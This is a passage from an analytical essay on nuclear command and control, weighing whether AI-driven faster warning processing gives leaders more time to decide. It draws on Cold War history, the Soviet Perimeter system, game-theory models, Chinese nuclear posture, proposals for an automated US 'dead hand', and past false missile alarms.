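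The testimony has weaknesses. Both men were defending systems they had spent much of their careers on. Danilevich also insisted that the General Staff had never seriously thought of striking first, which makes it hard to know how much pressure the slow missiles had caused. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that pre-emption remained the basic Soviet position, because the people who knew the systems doubted that they could ride out an attack and respond effectively. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, told them that a decision to pre-empt would have taken so long that only a response would have been possible. The Soviet Union was also acquiring missile submarines that could survive an attack, so the move away from pre-emption had more than one cause.

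The American and Soviet accounts can both be right, because American critics compared launch under attack with waiting, which surviving submarines and silos made possible, while Danilevich compared it with firing first. A missile that can be launched quickly gives less time to decide to a leader who would otherwise have waited until after the attack, and more to one who would otherwise have felt compelled to act before it.

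### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

Fast missiles don't help a leader who may be killed before ordering their launch. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the last years of the arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear such a "decapitation" in the late 1970s. NATO was then preparing to put American Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, a former official in the Communist Party's defense department, said these could only be aimed at the leadership in Moscow, because most Soviet missiles were out of their range.

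The Soviet response was a system called Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand. Its reported operation combines Korobushin's description with the summary that Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, draws from several accounts:

1. Leaders switch the system on in a crisis. It is normally off, which was Korobushin's answer when an interviewer asked whether an earthquake might trigger it.
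2. Sensors look for the effects of nuclear explosions, such as light, radioactivity and a jump in air pressure. Danilevich also mentioned shocks in the ground.
3. If the sensors register an attack, the system signals the General Staff and waits for a response.
4. If none comes, authority to launch passes from the General Staff to officers on duty elsewhere.
5. Command rockets lift off from specially hardened silos and transmit launch orders to the missiles that remain.

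Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in 2009 that it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders during a crisis. A leader who received an alarming but doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait. Nothing further would happen if the warning was false, because there would be no explosions, but a real attack would bring retaliation even if the leader was dead. The leader would no longer need to launch on a radar or satellite warning just to ensure retaliation.

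By Yarynich's account, Perimeter removed the launch deadline for a leader whose main worry was that retaliation might never happen. It would not have saved the silos under attack, so a leader who wanted to fire those missiles before they were hit still had to hurry. His explanation fits the system's secrecy, since a guarantee of retaliation can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, though it can still reassure its owner. But he was explaining the design many years later, and his account is not evidence that any Soviet leader felt less pressed to fire.

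Former officials also disagree about whether the automatic part existed. General Korobushin said in a December 1992 interview that the system was in place and that nobody would need to push a button. Four days later, Danilevich said in an interview for the same study that the Soviet Union had built command rockets that would signal an automatic launch after a massive hit. Asked about a version that would work if the leadership were dead, he said planners had rejected it because it could start an accidental nuclear war. In September 1993, Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed sensors to trigger the rockets, and that two senior officials had approved them. According to Surikov, Akhromeev then rejected the design on Korobushin's advice, and the trigger was "never realized". Akhromeev apparently made this decision after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984.

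All three men were well placed to know, but their accounts conflict. Hoffman's version may come closest to reconciling them. He told Daily Kos that the Soviet Union planned a fully automatic system, dropped it as too risky and kept men in a bunker as a "human firewall". In that case, the command rockets and sensors could both have been real, with the last step left to the duty officers. Horowitz still treats both the system's operation and the extent of its deployment as disputed. Anyone who cites Perimeter as a precedent, including the American writers who have proposed a similar system, therefore faces a large gap in the evidence. If the duty officers existed, they could have refused to fire on a false reading. Without them, the leader's extra time would have depended on the sensors making no mistakes while the system was on.

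Perimeter does support one of Horowitz's general claims, that states less confident in their ability to retaliate are more likely to take dangerous risks with automation. Surikov described that lack of confidence among the people who knew the Soviet systems best.

### Aiming missiles away and back again

In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that by the end of May neither country would keep its strategic missiles aimed at the other. The United States aimed many of its missiles at the open ocean, so that an accidental launch would be less likely to kill anyone. American crews could restore a missile's wartime target in about 10 seconds.

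The speed of retargeting may have made the agreement easier to accept. In the illustrative budget from the first section, retargeting would cut the president's deliberation time from 12 minutes to 11 minutes and 50 seconds. If retargeting had taken half an hour, the agreement would have meant giving up launch under attack, and military commanders would probably have opposed it.

This is the weakest of the historical cases. It rests on the timing and on how little the delay mattered, but the end of the Cold War also gave both presidents ample political reason to make a friendly gesture. Rapid retargeting added no time to decide during an attack. It let the two countries keep their missiles on a safer setting in peacetime, although neither could check the other's guidance computers. The pledge also offers little protection against a deliberate launch, because a crew can undo it in 10 seconds.

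### Steps that leaders can take back

The bomber example suggests that when leaders can reverse a step, or when it has no effect until a further condition is met, speeding it up lets them protect their forces first and decide later. Speeding up an irreversible step only gives them a later deadline for deciding, and may tempt planners to rely on meeting it.

Fail Safe fits the rule almost perfectly, because the fast step was reversible and a breakdown in communications led to no attack. Retargeting fits it less closely. Governments could accept the safe setting because crews could quickly undo it.

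Perimeter is harder to classify. Switching it on allowed a launch only if a condition was met, and that condition was stronger evidence of attack than any warning, since an explosion on one's own territory is much harder to mistake than a distant launch. But losing contact with leaders moved Perimeter closer to launch, whereas a bomber crew that heard nothing turned back. Leaders could switch the system off only while they were alive and in contact. After that, any human judgment depended on the duty officers, about whom accounts differ.

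Minuteman and its Soviet counterparts show that the rule is too simple. Launching a missile is irreversible, yet by Korobushin's figures the faster launch let Soviet leaders wait for radar confirmation. The American objection was that a president who could have waited much longer now had an option that expired within minutes. The effect of a faster launch system therefore also depends on what the leader would do without it. It adds a deadline for a leader who would otherwise ride out the attack, but it may add time for one who would otherwise fire first or on the first uncertain signal.

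Of the tools now under discussion, the rule favors those that speed up assessment over those that speed up the transmission of launch orders because, unlike a missile launch, an assessment can be withdrawn. This advantage disappears if a leader acts on the assessment before analysts can correct it.

Fast missiles also gave the other side less to observe. Preparing a slow missile took hours and could reveal it. Danilevich said the Americans detected the Soviet missiles in Cuba once crews had put them on their launch pads. In the late 1970s, American intelligence reported that as much as 70 percent of the Soviet intercontinental missile force could be ready to launch in about three minutes from its normal posture. William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, wrote that the "least comforting implication" was how little warning the United States might have. Danilevich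 thought faster launch gave Soviet leaders time to assemble, but Odom seemed to think it left American leaders with less time.

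## Whether rivals' reactions take the saved minutes back

The case against speed starts from Odom's worry that faster Soviet missiles meant less warning for Washington. The illustrative budget holds the warning window at 30 minutes while processing time shrinks, but a rival can shorten that window. It can station missiles closer, build missiles that sensors detect later, send them along unpredictable paths, or attack the sensors. A rival has reason to do any of these if it sees a faster command system as preparation for a first strike.

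### How large a reaction cancels the gain

Suppose new software cuts processing from 18 minutes to 14, and the rival responds by moving missiles closer, which cuts the warning window from 30 minutes to 24:

24 − 14 = 10

The president had 12 minutes to decide before anyone bought the software and now has 10. Since the software saved 4 minutes, the break-even loss is also 4 minutes:

change in deliberation time = minutes saved in processing − minutes lost from the warning window

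Buyers of the software can't be sure how the rival will react. If the chance of losing those 6 minutes is *q*, the average change is 4 − 6*q* minutes, which is a gain if *q* is below two-thirds. A cautious planner would want *q* well below that, because a minute matters more to a president who has 10 than to one who has 16.

It also matters why the rival moved its missiles. The table shows the president's deliberation time in each case.

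| | Rival leaves its missiles where they are (30-minute window) | Rival moves them closer (24-minute window) |
|---|---|---|
| Old processing (18 minutes) | 12 | 6 |
| New processing (14 minutes) | 16 | 10 |

If the software provoked the move, it left the president with 10 minutes instead of 12. If the rival was going to move its missiles anyway, the software left the president with 10 minutes instead of 6. A shrinking window is therefore evidence against faster processing only if the faster processing caused it to shrink.

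If a rival buys the same software, the other side keeps the minutes it saved. Faster processing in Moscow gives Russian leaders more time but doesn't change how long a missile takes to reach Washington. If both sides competed only in processing speed, both leaders would end up with 16 minutes. Leaders lose the saved minutes when a rival responds with different weapons or a plan to fire earlier.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

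In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling explained why a state with no wish to attack might still fire early. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, or because he thinks the other fears being shot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A temptation to strike first that may be too small to matter by itself can grow when each side has to allow for the other's temptation.

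A simple game shows when rivals' reactions take the saved minutes back. Two states, A and B, have each saved 4 minutes. Each can *keep* them for deliberation or *spend* them by planning to launch 4 minutes sooner. The payoffs are invented, higher numbers are better, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | B keeps the minutes | B spends them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the minutes** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A spends them** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

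Both states do best when both keep the saved minutes for deciding. A state that rushes while the other waits gets a payoff of 3, because it needlessly risks starting a war by mistake. A state that waits while the other rushes gets 0, because it may lose its missiles before its leader has decided.

Mutual restraint is stable in this game, since a state that abandons it alone drops from 4 to 3. Unfortunately mutual haste is stable as well, since a state that abandons it alone drops from 2 to 0. Which one they end up with depends on trust. If A puts the chance that B will wait at *p*, A does better by waiting when

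4*p* ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* ≥ 2/3

A state that is 60 percent confident that its rival will wait will therefore rush, even though it would prefer that both waited. The rival can work this out and will become less confident that the state will wait.

The amount of trust required depends on what happens when one state waits and the other doesn't:

| Situation | Payoff for waiting while the other rushes | Payoff for rushing while the other waits | When waiting is the better choice |
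|---|---|---|---|
| Many missiles exposed | 0 | 3 | If *p* is at least 2/3 |
| Fewer missiles exposed | 1 | 3 | If *p* is at least 1/2 |
| Retaliation assured even after waiting | 2½ | 3 | Always |
| Speed makes a disarming first strike possible | 0 | 5 | Never |

Restraint does not depend on trust in the third or fourth case, because the third requires none and even complete trust would not produce restraint in the fourth. This fits Schelling's condition, quoted by Horowitz and colleagues, that a balance is stable "only when neither, in striking first, can destroy the other's ability to ...".

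Faster processing can do harm just by lowering *p*, even if the payoffs stay the same. A rival can photograph silos and count submarines, but it has to guess whether a president will use four extra minutes to think, and those guesses may be getting worse. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, argues that widening perception gaps increasingly shape the nuclear relationship between China and the United States, more than deliberate strategy does.

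### What haste gains a state that only wants to retaliate

The payoff of 0 for waiting is open to challenge. A state that only wants to retaliate gains nothing by giving the order before the launch deadline. With 4 minutes saved in the early steps, the president can order a launch at minute 6 or at minute 22, and the silo missiles escape either way. Ordering it at minute 6 gives up 16 minutes in which somebody might discover that the warning is false. An attacker hoping to disarm the country would have prepared on an enormous scale, and retaliating a few minutes sooner would not stop the warheads already in flight.

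There are exceptions. Bombers that take off sooner are more likely to survive, although they can also turn back. A president who wants to destroy missiles the attacker has held in reserve may catch more of them by firing early. But that is counterforce, and the gain is greatest for a state that goes first, because its opponent can otherwise move its mobile missiles and launch its silo missiles before they are hit. If speed is worth so little for retaliation, a rival may reasonably wonder why a state has paid for it. Giving the president longer to think is a good reason, but the rival has to believe that it is the real one.

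The same point applies to the fear of a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. In an intercontinental nuclear exchange, missiles take about half an hour to arrive however fast the computers are, so replying within seconds has no advantage over replying within minutes. A race to automate decisions is much more likely in cyber operations or short-range combat, where a weapon can take effect almost as soon as someone decides to use it and whoever decides first may win.

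But a fast conventional war may also affect nuclear forces. The *Introduction* to a 2026 journal roundtable on emerging technologies notes that some satellites and communication networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attack meant to blind conventional forces could look like the start of a nuclear first strike. It could also directly shorten the president's time to decide. Suppose a cyberattack has disabled the infrared satellites, and the first sign of a missile is a radar report at minute 15 of its flight. The warning window is then 15 minutes, and even the faster system leaves the president only 1 minute, with no second sensor to confirm the report.

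Horowitz, in the same roundtable, adds that a government may fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned nuclear decision. It might then adopt launch on warning or authorize commanders in advance to fire. He also gives the opposing view that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, but acknowledges that this argument is weaker where conventional and nuclear command systems are mixed together. The danger of spillover seems real, but it comes from faster conventional and cyber fighting, not from giving a president the nuclear briefing sooner.

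### Missiles that leave less warning

Warning times were falling long before anyone thought of using AI to regain the lost minutes. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, nuclear specialists who taught for the Air Force, call this problem "attack-time compression" and trace it from Soviet bombers through land-based missiles to submarine missiles. The Soviet Union had ample reason to build all of these weapons regardless of how quickly American officers processed a warning.

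Hypersonic weapons are the latest stage. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after its launch. Faster software could not preserve the option of launch under attack in that case, because processing would outlast the missile's flight whether it took 14 minutes or 18.

Hypersonic gliders get much closer to their targets than intercontinental missiles do before anyone detects them, although they do not fly substantially faster, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The article says this cuts the time to decide to less than 10 minutes. That seems too simple for a glider launched on an intercontinental missile, because only the radar report comes late. If radar confirmation is delayed by 6 minutes, the president has 6 minutes to decide instead of 12, although the flight still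 takes 30.

These weapons have well-documented purposes unrelated to American processing speed. Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that Russia designed its exotic new delivery systems to get around missile defenses. In its annual report on China, published in December 2025 and covering events up to the start of that year, the Pentagon credits China with the world's leading hypersonic arsenal. It also confirms that China has deployed the DF-27, a conventionally armed missile with a range of up to 8,000 kilometers, enough to reach Alaska, Hawaii and the northwest of the continental United States. In The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026), Andrew Erickson of the U.S. Naval War College traces China's conventional missile program to the early 1990s, just after American precision weapons impressed Beijing in the Gulf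 War.

Each of these programs shortens some country's warning time or makes the warning harder to interpret. On the available evidence, though, leaders would have had less time to decide even without the faster software, so the software is worth having.

### China's move towards launch under attack

For half a century China planned to retaliate only after an attack. It had around two hundred weapons and stored the warheads apart from the missiles. Defence24's *Launch on warning* explains that early warning had no role in this plan because a few extra minutes could not affect a response that would come after the strike.

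In 2019 the Pentagon treated Chinese interest in launching on warning as an aspiration, but by 2023 it described China as putting an "early warning counterstrike" into practice. David Logan and Phillip Saunders, in a July 2025 study for a Pentagon agency, concluded that China now has the necessary sensors, missiles that can launch within minutes, and a command chain that can decide in time. Defence24 reports estimates of three to five warning satellites, and at least seven large radars with a range of around 4,000 kilometers. At about 7 kilometers a second, an intercontinental missile covers that distance in under 10 minutes. If Chinese officers wait for radar to confirm an attack on a target near the radar, their leader may have only a few minutes left to decide.

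This change gives China's leader less time to decide by imposing a launch deadline where there was none. The American president has as much warning time as before, because Chinese missiles take just as long to arrive, but faces a greater risk that China will launch because of a false alarm.

China's reasons predate the American speeches about AI in nuclear command. It began building the large radars in 2009. *Страх в Китай*, a Bulgarian summary of a New York Times report, says Xi Jinping started expanding the nuclear force about a decade ago so that enough of it would survive a first strike. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. Avaz's *Kina gradi nuklearnu silu bez presedana, raspoređuje više od 100 raketa* cites a draft Pentagon report, seen by Reuters, that says China has probably put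 more than 100 solid-fuel missiles into its newest silo fields. Those silos give China the same motive to launch under attack that the Minuteman force gave the United States.

There is some evidence that faster American processing worries people in China. The New York Times report drew on more than 100 studies by Chinese civilian and military researchers, and on interviews with experts and former American officials. Researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences argued that AI could speed up American decisions in a crisis and leave rivals less time to react. This is very close to what a rival would think if the competitive argument were right. But these are researchers' warnings, reported second-hand, and they do not establish that Beijing has bought a missile or changed a plan in response. American AI cannot have started China's move towards launch under attack, though it may still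 speed up that move.

### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

Some of the Chinese researchers feared, more specifically, that AI would help the United States find China's missiles. Faster detection and targeting might expose more of the arsenal and, in an extreme case, make a first strike look feasible to American leaders. That would move the game towards its fourth case, in which waiting is never worthwhile.

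Horowitz describes how drones could watch mobile launchers continuously while software combined their reports with other intelligence almost in real time. Horowitz also describes how sensors in narrow sea passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect a passing submarine. The U.S. Navy's research office ran a project called Task Force Ocean that sought to train software to outperform people at tracking.

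He doubts that this would be enough for a disarming strike. An attacker would have to follow all the launchers at once across a large country and pass their positions to weapons that take time to arrive. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometers an hour, the attacker needs 15 minutes to process a sighting, and the missile flies for 30 minutes, the launcher could be 30 kilometers from where it was seen when the warhead lands. Tracking submarines is even harder. Underwater drones have limited power, communicating through seawater is difficult, and watching even the known passages would take a great many sensors.

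Faster processing would still help this attacker much more than it would help a state that only wants to retaliate. If software cut the 15 minutes to 1, the launcher could travel only about 21 kilometers, and the attacker would have less than half the area to cover. That area would remain far too large for a single warhead, but a rival would notice the trend. The rival has also just watched the United States use AI against Iran. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of that war, while drones circled looking for hidden missiles. Iran is a much weaker opponent than China or Russia, so the campaign does not prove that anyone could find their nuclear launchers.

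Rivals probably have more to fear from this kind of speed than from a quicker briefing for the president, but they may be unable to tell the two apart. Software that combines satellite and radar data to confirm a warning looks from the outside much like software that combines them to find targets.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin thought American leaders were running out of time to decide, and in 2019 they set out four responses. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to attack. It could station missiles close to its adversaries, so that they too had less time. Or it could build an AI-based command system that would detect an attack, choose a response the president had already approved, and direct the forces to carry it out.

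In the third response, Lowther and McGiffin openly proposed creating the danger described in the competitive argument. They suggested putting a new nuclear cruise missile on ships and submarines as well as bombers. They hoped the shared danger would push both sides to negotiate, as they believed it had before the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. They admitted that a race for first-strike dominance would follow if one nuclear power refused to take part.

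Their reasoning documents half of the feared cycle. They wanted faster processing, and shorter warning for the other side, because the rivals' new missiles had shortened their own side's warning. The competitive argument also depends on a country shortening its rival's warning because the rival has learned to process an attack faster, and they did not give that reason for proposing to shorten Russia's or China's.

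The AI system attracted most of the attention. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, which Lowther and McGiffin wrote for War on the Rocks five years after the first article, described how it might work. In peacetime, a newly elected president would review a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the earlier choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would select that response and authorize it without the president. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary.

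Manual mode might well give a president more time, or at least a better start. Automatic mode leaves no time to deliberate during an attack. Lowther and McGiffin would reply that it moves the deliberation to a calmer moment, and that today's presidents do not take part in the exercises at all. The second point is a fair criticism of current practice, but a president deciding in peacetime can't know what the crisis will be about or how reliable the warning will look. By most accounts, Perimeter at least waited for nuclear explosions, whereas the American system in automatic mode would act on the apparent detection of incoming weapons.

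Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, whom Lowther and McGiffin quote, complained that a call for an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" was too vague to allow the debate they wanted about the technical merits of using AI in nuclear command. Schwartz and Horowitz object that an automated launch system could malfunction or be hacked, and that people might not understand how one based on machine learning reached its decisions. As a safeguard, Lowther and McGiffin propose having several algorithms of different designs assess the same data, with a person stepping in whenever the algorithms disagree. This does not help if all the algorithms make the same mistake.

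Rivals might respond to such a system with restraint, as its supporters hope. They might also conclude that the president could no longer stop a mistaken launch, and put their own forces on higher alert.

### Experiments on automated threats

A state might also automate its launch decisions to frighten an opponent. Schelling compared nuclear confrontations to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether giving the decision to a computer would have this effect.

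Three survey experiments in the United Kingdom were all set in 2030, after a Russian invasion of Estonia. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at the United Kingdom and other European countries if NATO did so. This nuclear threat had two versions. In one, the Russian military had orders to carry out the threat, and people remained in control. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Members of the public read only one of the nuclear versions, while members of Parliament read both, in random order.

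The second public experiment was a harder test because it dropped a sentence saying a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The experiment on members of Parliament used the same milder wording.

| Effect of an automated threat, compared with a human-controlled one | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
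|---|---|---|---|
| More believable | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| More willing to back down | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| More fear of accidental nuclear use | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The politicians did not think the automated threat was more likely to be carried out, yet they were more willing to give in to it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their own estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. Another possible explanation is that an automated system would give them a better excuse for backing down.

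These results show that automation appeals to aggressive states for a reason unrelated to saving time. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". They also note that a government would struggle to prove that its system was real and switched on, and would have a reason to bluff.

The first experiment also roughly tests how people react to a rival's automation. Compared with the vague warning, explicit nuclear threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous, raised support for military spending and lowered support for nuclear disarmament. But the automated threat had no significantly greater effect on any of these than the human-controlled one. Schwartz and Horowitz think this may be partly because the answers were already close to the ends of the scale. Taken at face value, the result suggests that people wanted more weapons because Russia had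 threatened them, and cared much less about who or what would carry out the threat. Governments may respond differently. The experiments also concerned automated launch, so they provide little evidence about how a rival would see faster warning.

### Which states are most likely to take risks with automation

Horowitz argues that the answer depends mainly on how confident a government is in its second-strike capability. A government that is sure it can retaliate has little to gain from an automated system that might fail. On this view, the United States has been cautious about using AI in the core of its nuclear system because it trusts its forces to survive, while North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, which may feel more vulnerable, would be more tempted to use it.

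The thesis has the same logic as the game's third case, in which a state that can retaliate after waiting has no need to rush. Lowther and McGiffin, though American, fit the thesis too, because they began from the belief that the United States might no longer be able to respond in time. The thesis also helps predict when faster processing will provoke a rival. Software that helps find the rival's mobile missiles is much more likely to bring a dangerous response than software that only confirms a warning sooner, because only the first weakens, or appears to weaken, the rival's ability to retaliate.

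Horowitz says the evidence to test any of this does not yet exist. The examples also fit other explanations. He attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon underwater drone, to its weak conventional forces, which make it rely more on nuclear ones. He also suggests that authoritarian governments may like automation because they distrust their own soldiers. North Korea has all of these motives, so its choices could not show which one mattered.

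AI Frontiers argues the opposite, that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than elected ones to let anyone or anything else make such a decision. In China, the authority to launch rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects published by the Chinese military, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions, though secret projects would not appear among them. China has had more reason than the United States or Russia to doubt that its forces would survive a first strike, but its visible response so far has been to build more missiles, improve its warning systems and prepare to launch sooner, with humans still making the decision.

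## Whether faster warning keeps its checks against false alarms

Even if no rival reacts to it, a faster warning system can leave a leader worse off by letting more false alarms through. If a missile comes into the radar's view at minute 5 and matching its track with the satellite report takes a minute, the president's briefing begins at minute 6. Software that matches them instantly saves that minute. Dropping the radar check saves four minutes, because the briefing can begin at minute 2, but the president then deliberates over a report that nobody has confirmed. Anyone who claims to have saved several minutes at this step should therefore explain whether the radar check was kept.

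### Test data and a faulty chip

On November 9, 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. Simulated data from a test had entered the live computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

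The sensors had detected no attack, which gave officers a way to expose the error. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that NORAD recognized and corrected it in three minutes, while the National Security Archive reports that NORAD reached its conclusion after eight. The two figures may measure different things, since an officer can recognize an error well before a command formally rules out an attack. Three minutes fit within the four allotted to confirmation and assessment, but taking eight would leave the president 8 minutes instead of 12. In a submarine attack, eight minutes would run past the launch deadline.

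Faster automation could have helped in 1979 by instantly comparing the attack shown on the computers with direct reports from the sensors. Software that checked only whether the computers showed what looked like a Soviet attack could have done harm by confirming the false alarm, because the computers were showing test data that simulated one.

The alarms of 1980 are better documented. This is the sequence on June 3, from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum by Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter:

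| Minutes after the first false display | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles, and the count quickly jumps to 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC sends its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | A Pentagon display begins to show 200, and the duty officer convenes a conference |
| Soon afterwards | The Pentagon display shows 220 missiles that have supposedly already landed. The duty officer convenes a more senior conference, and NORAD reports that there is no attack |
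| 32 | The senior conference ends |
| 33 | SAC's alert ends |

The cause was a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, lists three clues that convinced the command posts within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. SAC and the Pentagon could check the warning against sensor data because some satellites and radars sent their data straight to them as well as to NORAD. But NORAD's own staff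 could not see what their computers were sending out.

After June 3, technicians installed a program to catch the error automatically. The program missed the error when it recurred on June 6, and SAC's crews started their engines again. People handled the second alarm better than the first. NORAD immediately declared no confidence in the displays, officers dealt with the alarm without a senior conference, and SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes, compared with 33 on June 3.

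The later repairs included faster checks and a slower one. New software checked that each outgoing message matched what NORAD had put in, which computers can do much faster than people. The line test got its own format, so a stray digit could no longer look like a missile. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber force at any sign of an attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. The Air Force accepted a small delay for the bombers to reduce false alerts.

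Two other alarms in those months began with real objects. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a rocket body falling out of orbit as a missile launch. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the early track of one seemed to point towards the United States. A quick search of a catalog of orbiting objects might have resolved the October alarm sooner. Resolving the March alarm required tracking more of the missile's flight, which faster computers cannot speed up.

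### Soviet and Russian alarms

The timing of the best-known Soviet false alarm, in September 1983, is harder to reconstruct because the story rests largely on the recollections of Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch. Oko, a satellite warning system, reported five American missiles. Horowitz and colleagues describe a siren, a red screen flashing the word "launch", and an automated report that rated confidence in the strike as "highest". Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about 50/50 and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

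In the January 2025 CSIS debate, Scharre stressed two things that Petrov knew and the system did not take into account. An American surprise attack should have involved far more than five missiles, and the satellite system was new, so it might well have faults. Sending Oko's report straight to Soviet leaders would have saved whatever time Petrov spent thinking, but it would also have removed the check his doubts provided. A programmer could have written a rule to discount reports of small attacks, but the same rule might have screened out a real attempt to kill the leadership with a few missiles.

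In January 1995 Russian radars picked up a scientific rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. By the usual account, its path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase before officers concluded that the rocket was no threat. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The radar was working properly, and a second sensor might only have confirmed that there was a rocket. Faster processing would have brought the alarm to Yeltsin sooner, but the crews needed their own government to pass on the notice faster.

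### How reassuring the record is

Chambers and colleagues concluded in 2019 that officials had correctly identified every past false missile warning before a president had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They called the chance of a massive American launch against no real threat "extremely low" and noted that safeguards had improved over time. Hart and Goldwater had similarly concluded that the United States came nowhere near starting a nuclear war in June 1980, because people correctly evaluated the false information from the machines.

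Officials who dealt with the 1980 alarms were less comfortable. Brown told Carter that the failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and called the situation very serious, but he still believed the safeguards would prevent any offensive action based on false information. In another memorandum that year, described by Time, he warned that the automated parts of the system might occasionally produce misleading indications, but he saw no chance that anyone would take an irreversible action because of them.

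The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". GAO had warned of serious problems with NORAD's computers, but the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the test data appeared on its screens. False reports continued after the repairs, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of later testimony. A false alarm can also worry the other side even when nobody acts on it. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter about the "tremendous danger" of the 1979 error (UPI, 2019).

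The record is also short. Four alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to a senior conference, and adding 1983 and 1995 makes six serious cases. Suppose that each such alarm had a one-in-ten chance of ending in a mistaken launch. The chance of getting through all six safely would be

0.9⁶ = 0.53

or slightly better than even. Six safe outcomes therefore can't show that the risk per alarm is small. The stronger evidence for the reassuring view is that officers in 1980 suspected an error from the beginning and had good reasons for doing so.

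None of the six alarms happened during a war between nuclear powers. Chambers and colleagues themselves think the greater danger lies in a conflict, when leaders short of time might misread a real but confusing situation. Sensors may also be damaged by then, so officers could no longer treat a blank radar screen as evidence that nothing is coming. Chambers and colleagues add that a third party might hack the warning system and insert a false attack, a risk that barely existed in 1980.

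A false alarm can also make people too slow to believe a real warning. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had identified the June error, and wondered whether the same staff could have handled a real attack that followed stray data. Brown told Carter he was determined to prevent repeated false alarms from causing officers to ignore a real one.

### What a second sensor is worth

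False warnings greatly outnumber real ones because nuclear attacks are rare. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 more in the first half of 1980. That is about one every four days, and none of the threats was real.

A calculation with invented inputs shows how much confirmation helps. Imagine 10 million occasions on which a sensor checks for an attack, and suppose that:

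- an attack is really under way on 1 occasion in 100,000, or 100 times in all
- each sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks
- each sensor reports an attack on 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when there is none

The first sensor correctly reports 99 attacks, but it also gives about 10,000 false alarms. A warning from this sensor alone is therefore real about 1 percent of the time:

99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.01

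Now add a second sensor whose errors have nothing to do with those of the first. It confirms 98 of the 99 detected attacks and, by coincidence, repeats only 10 of the 10,000 false alarms:

98 ÷ (98 + 10) ≈ 0.91

A confirmed warning is real 91 percent of the time. If the second sensor detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 10,000, and officers can stand down with some confidence. But 1 of the 99 detected attacks goes unconfirmed.

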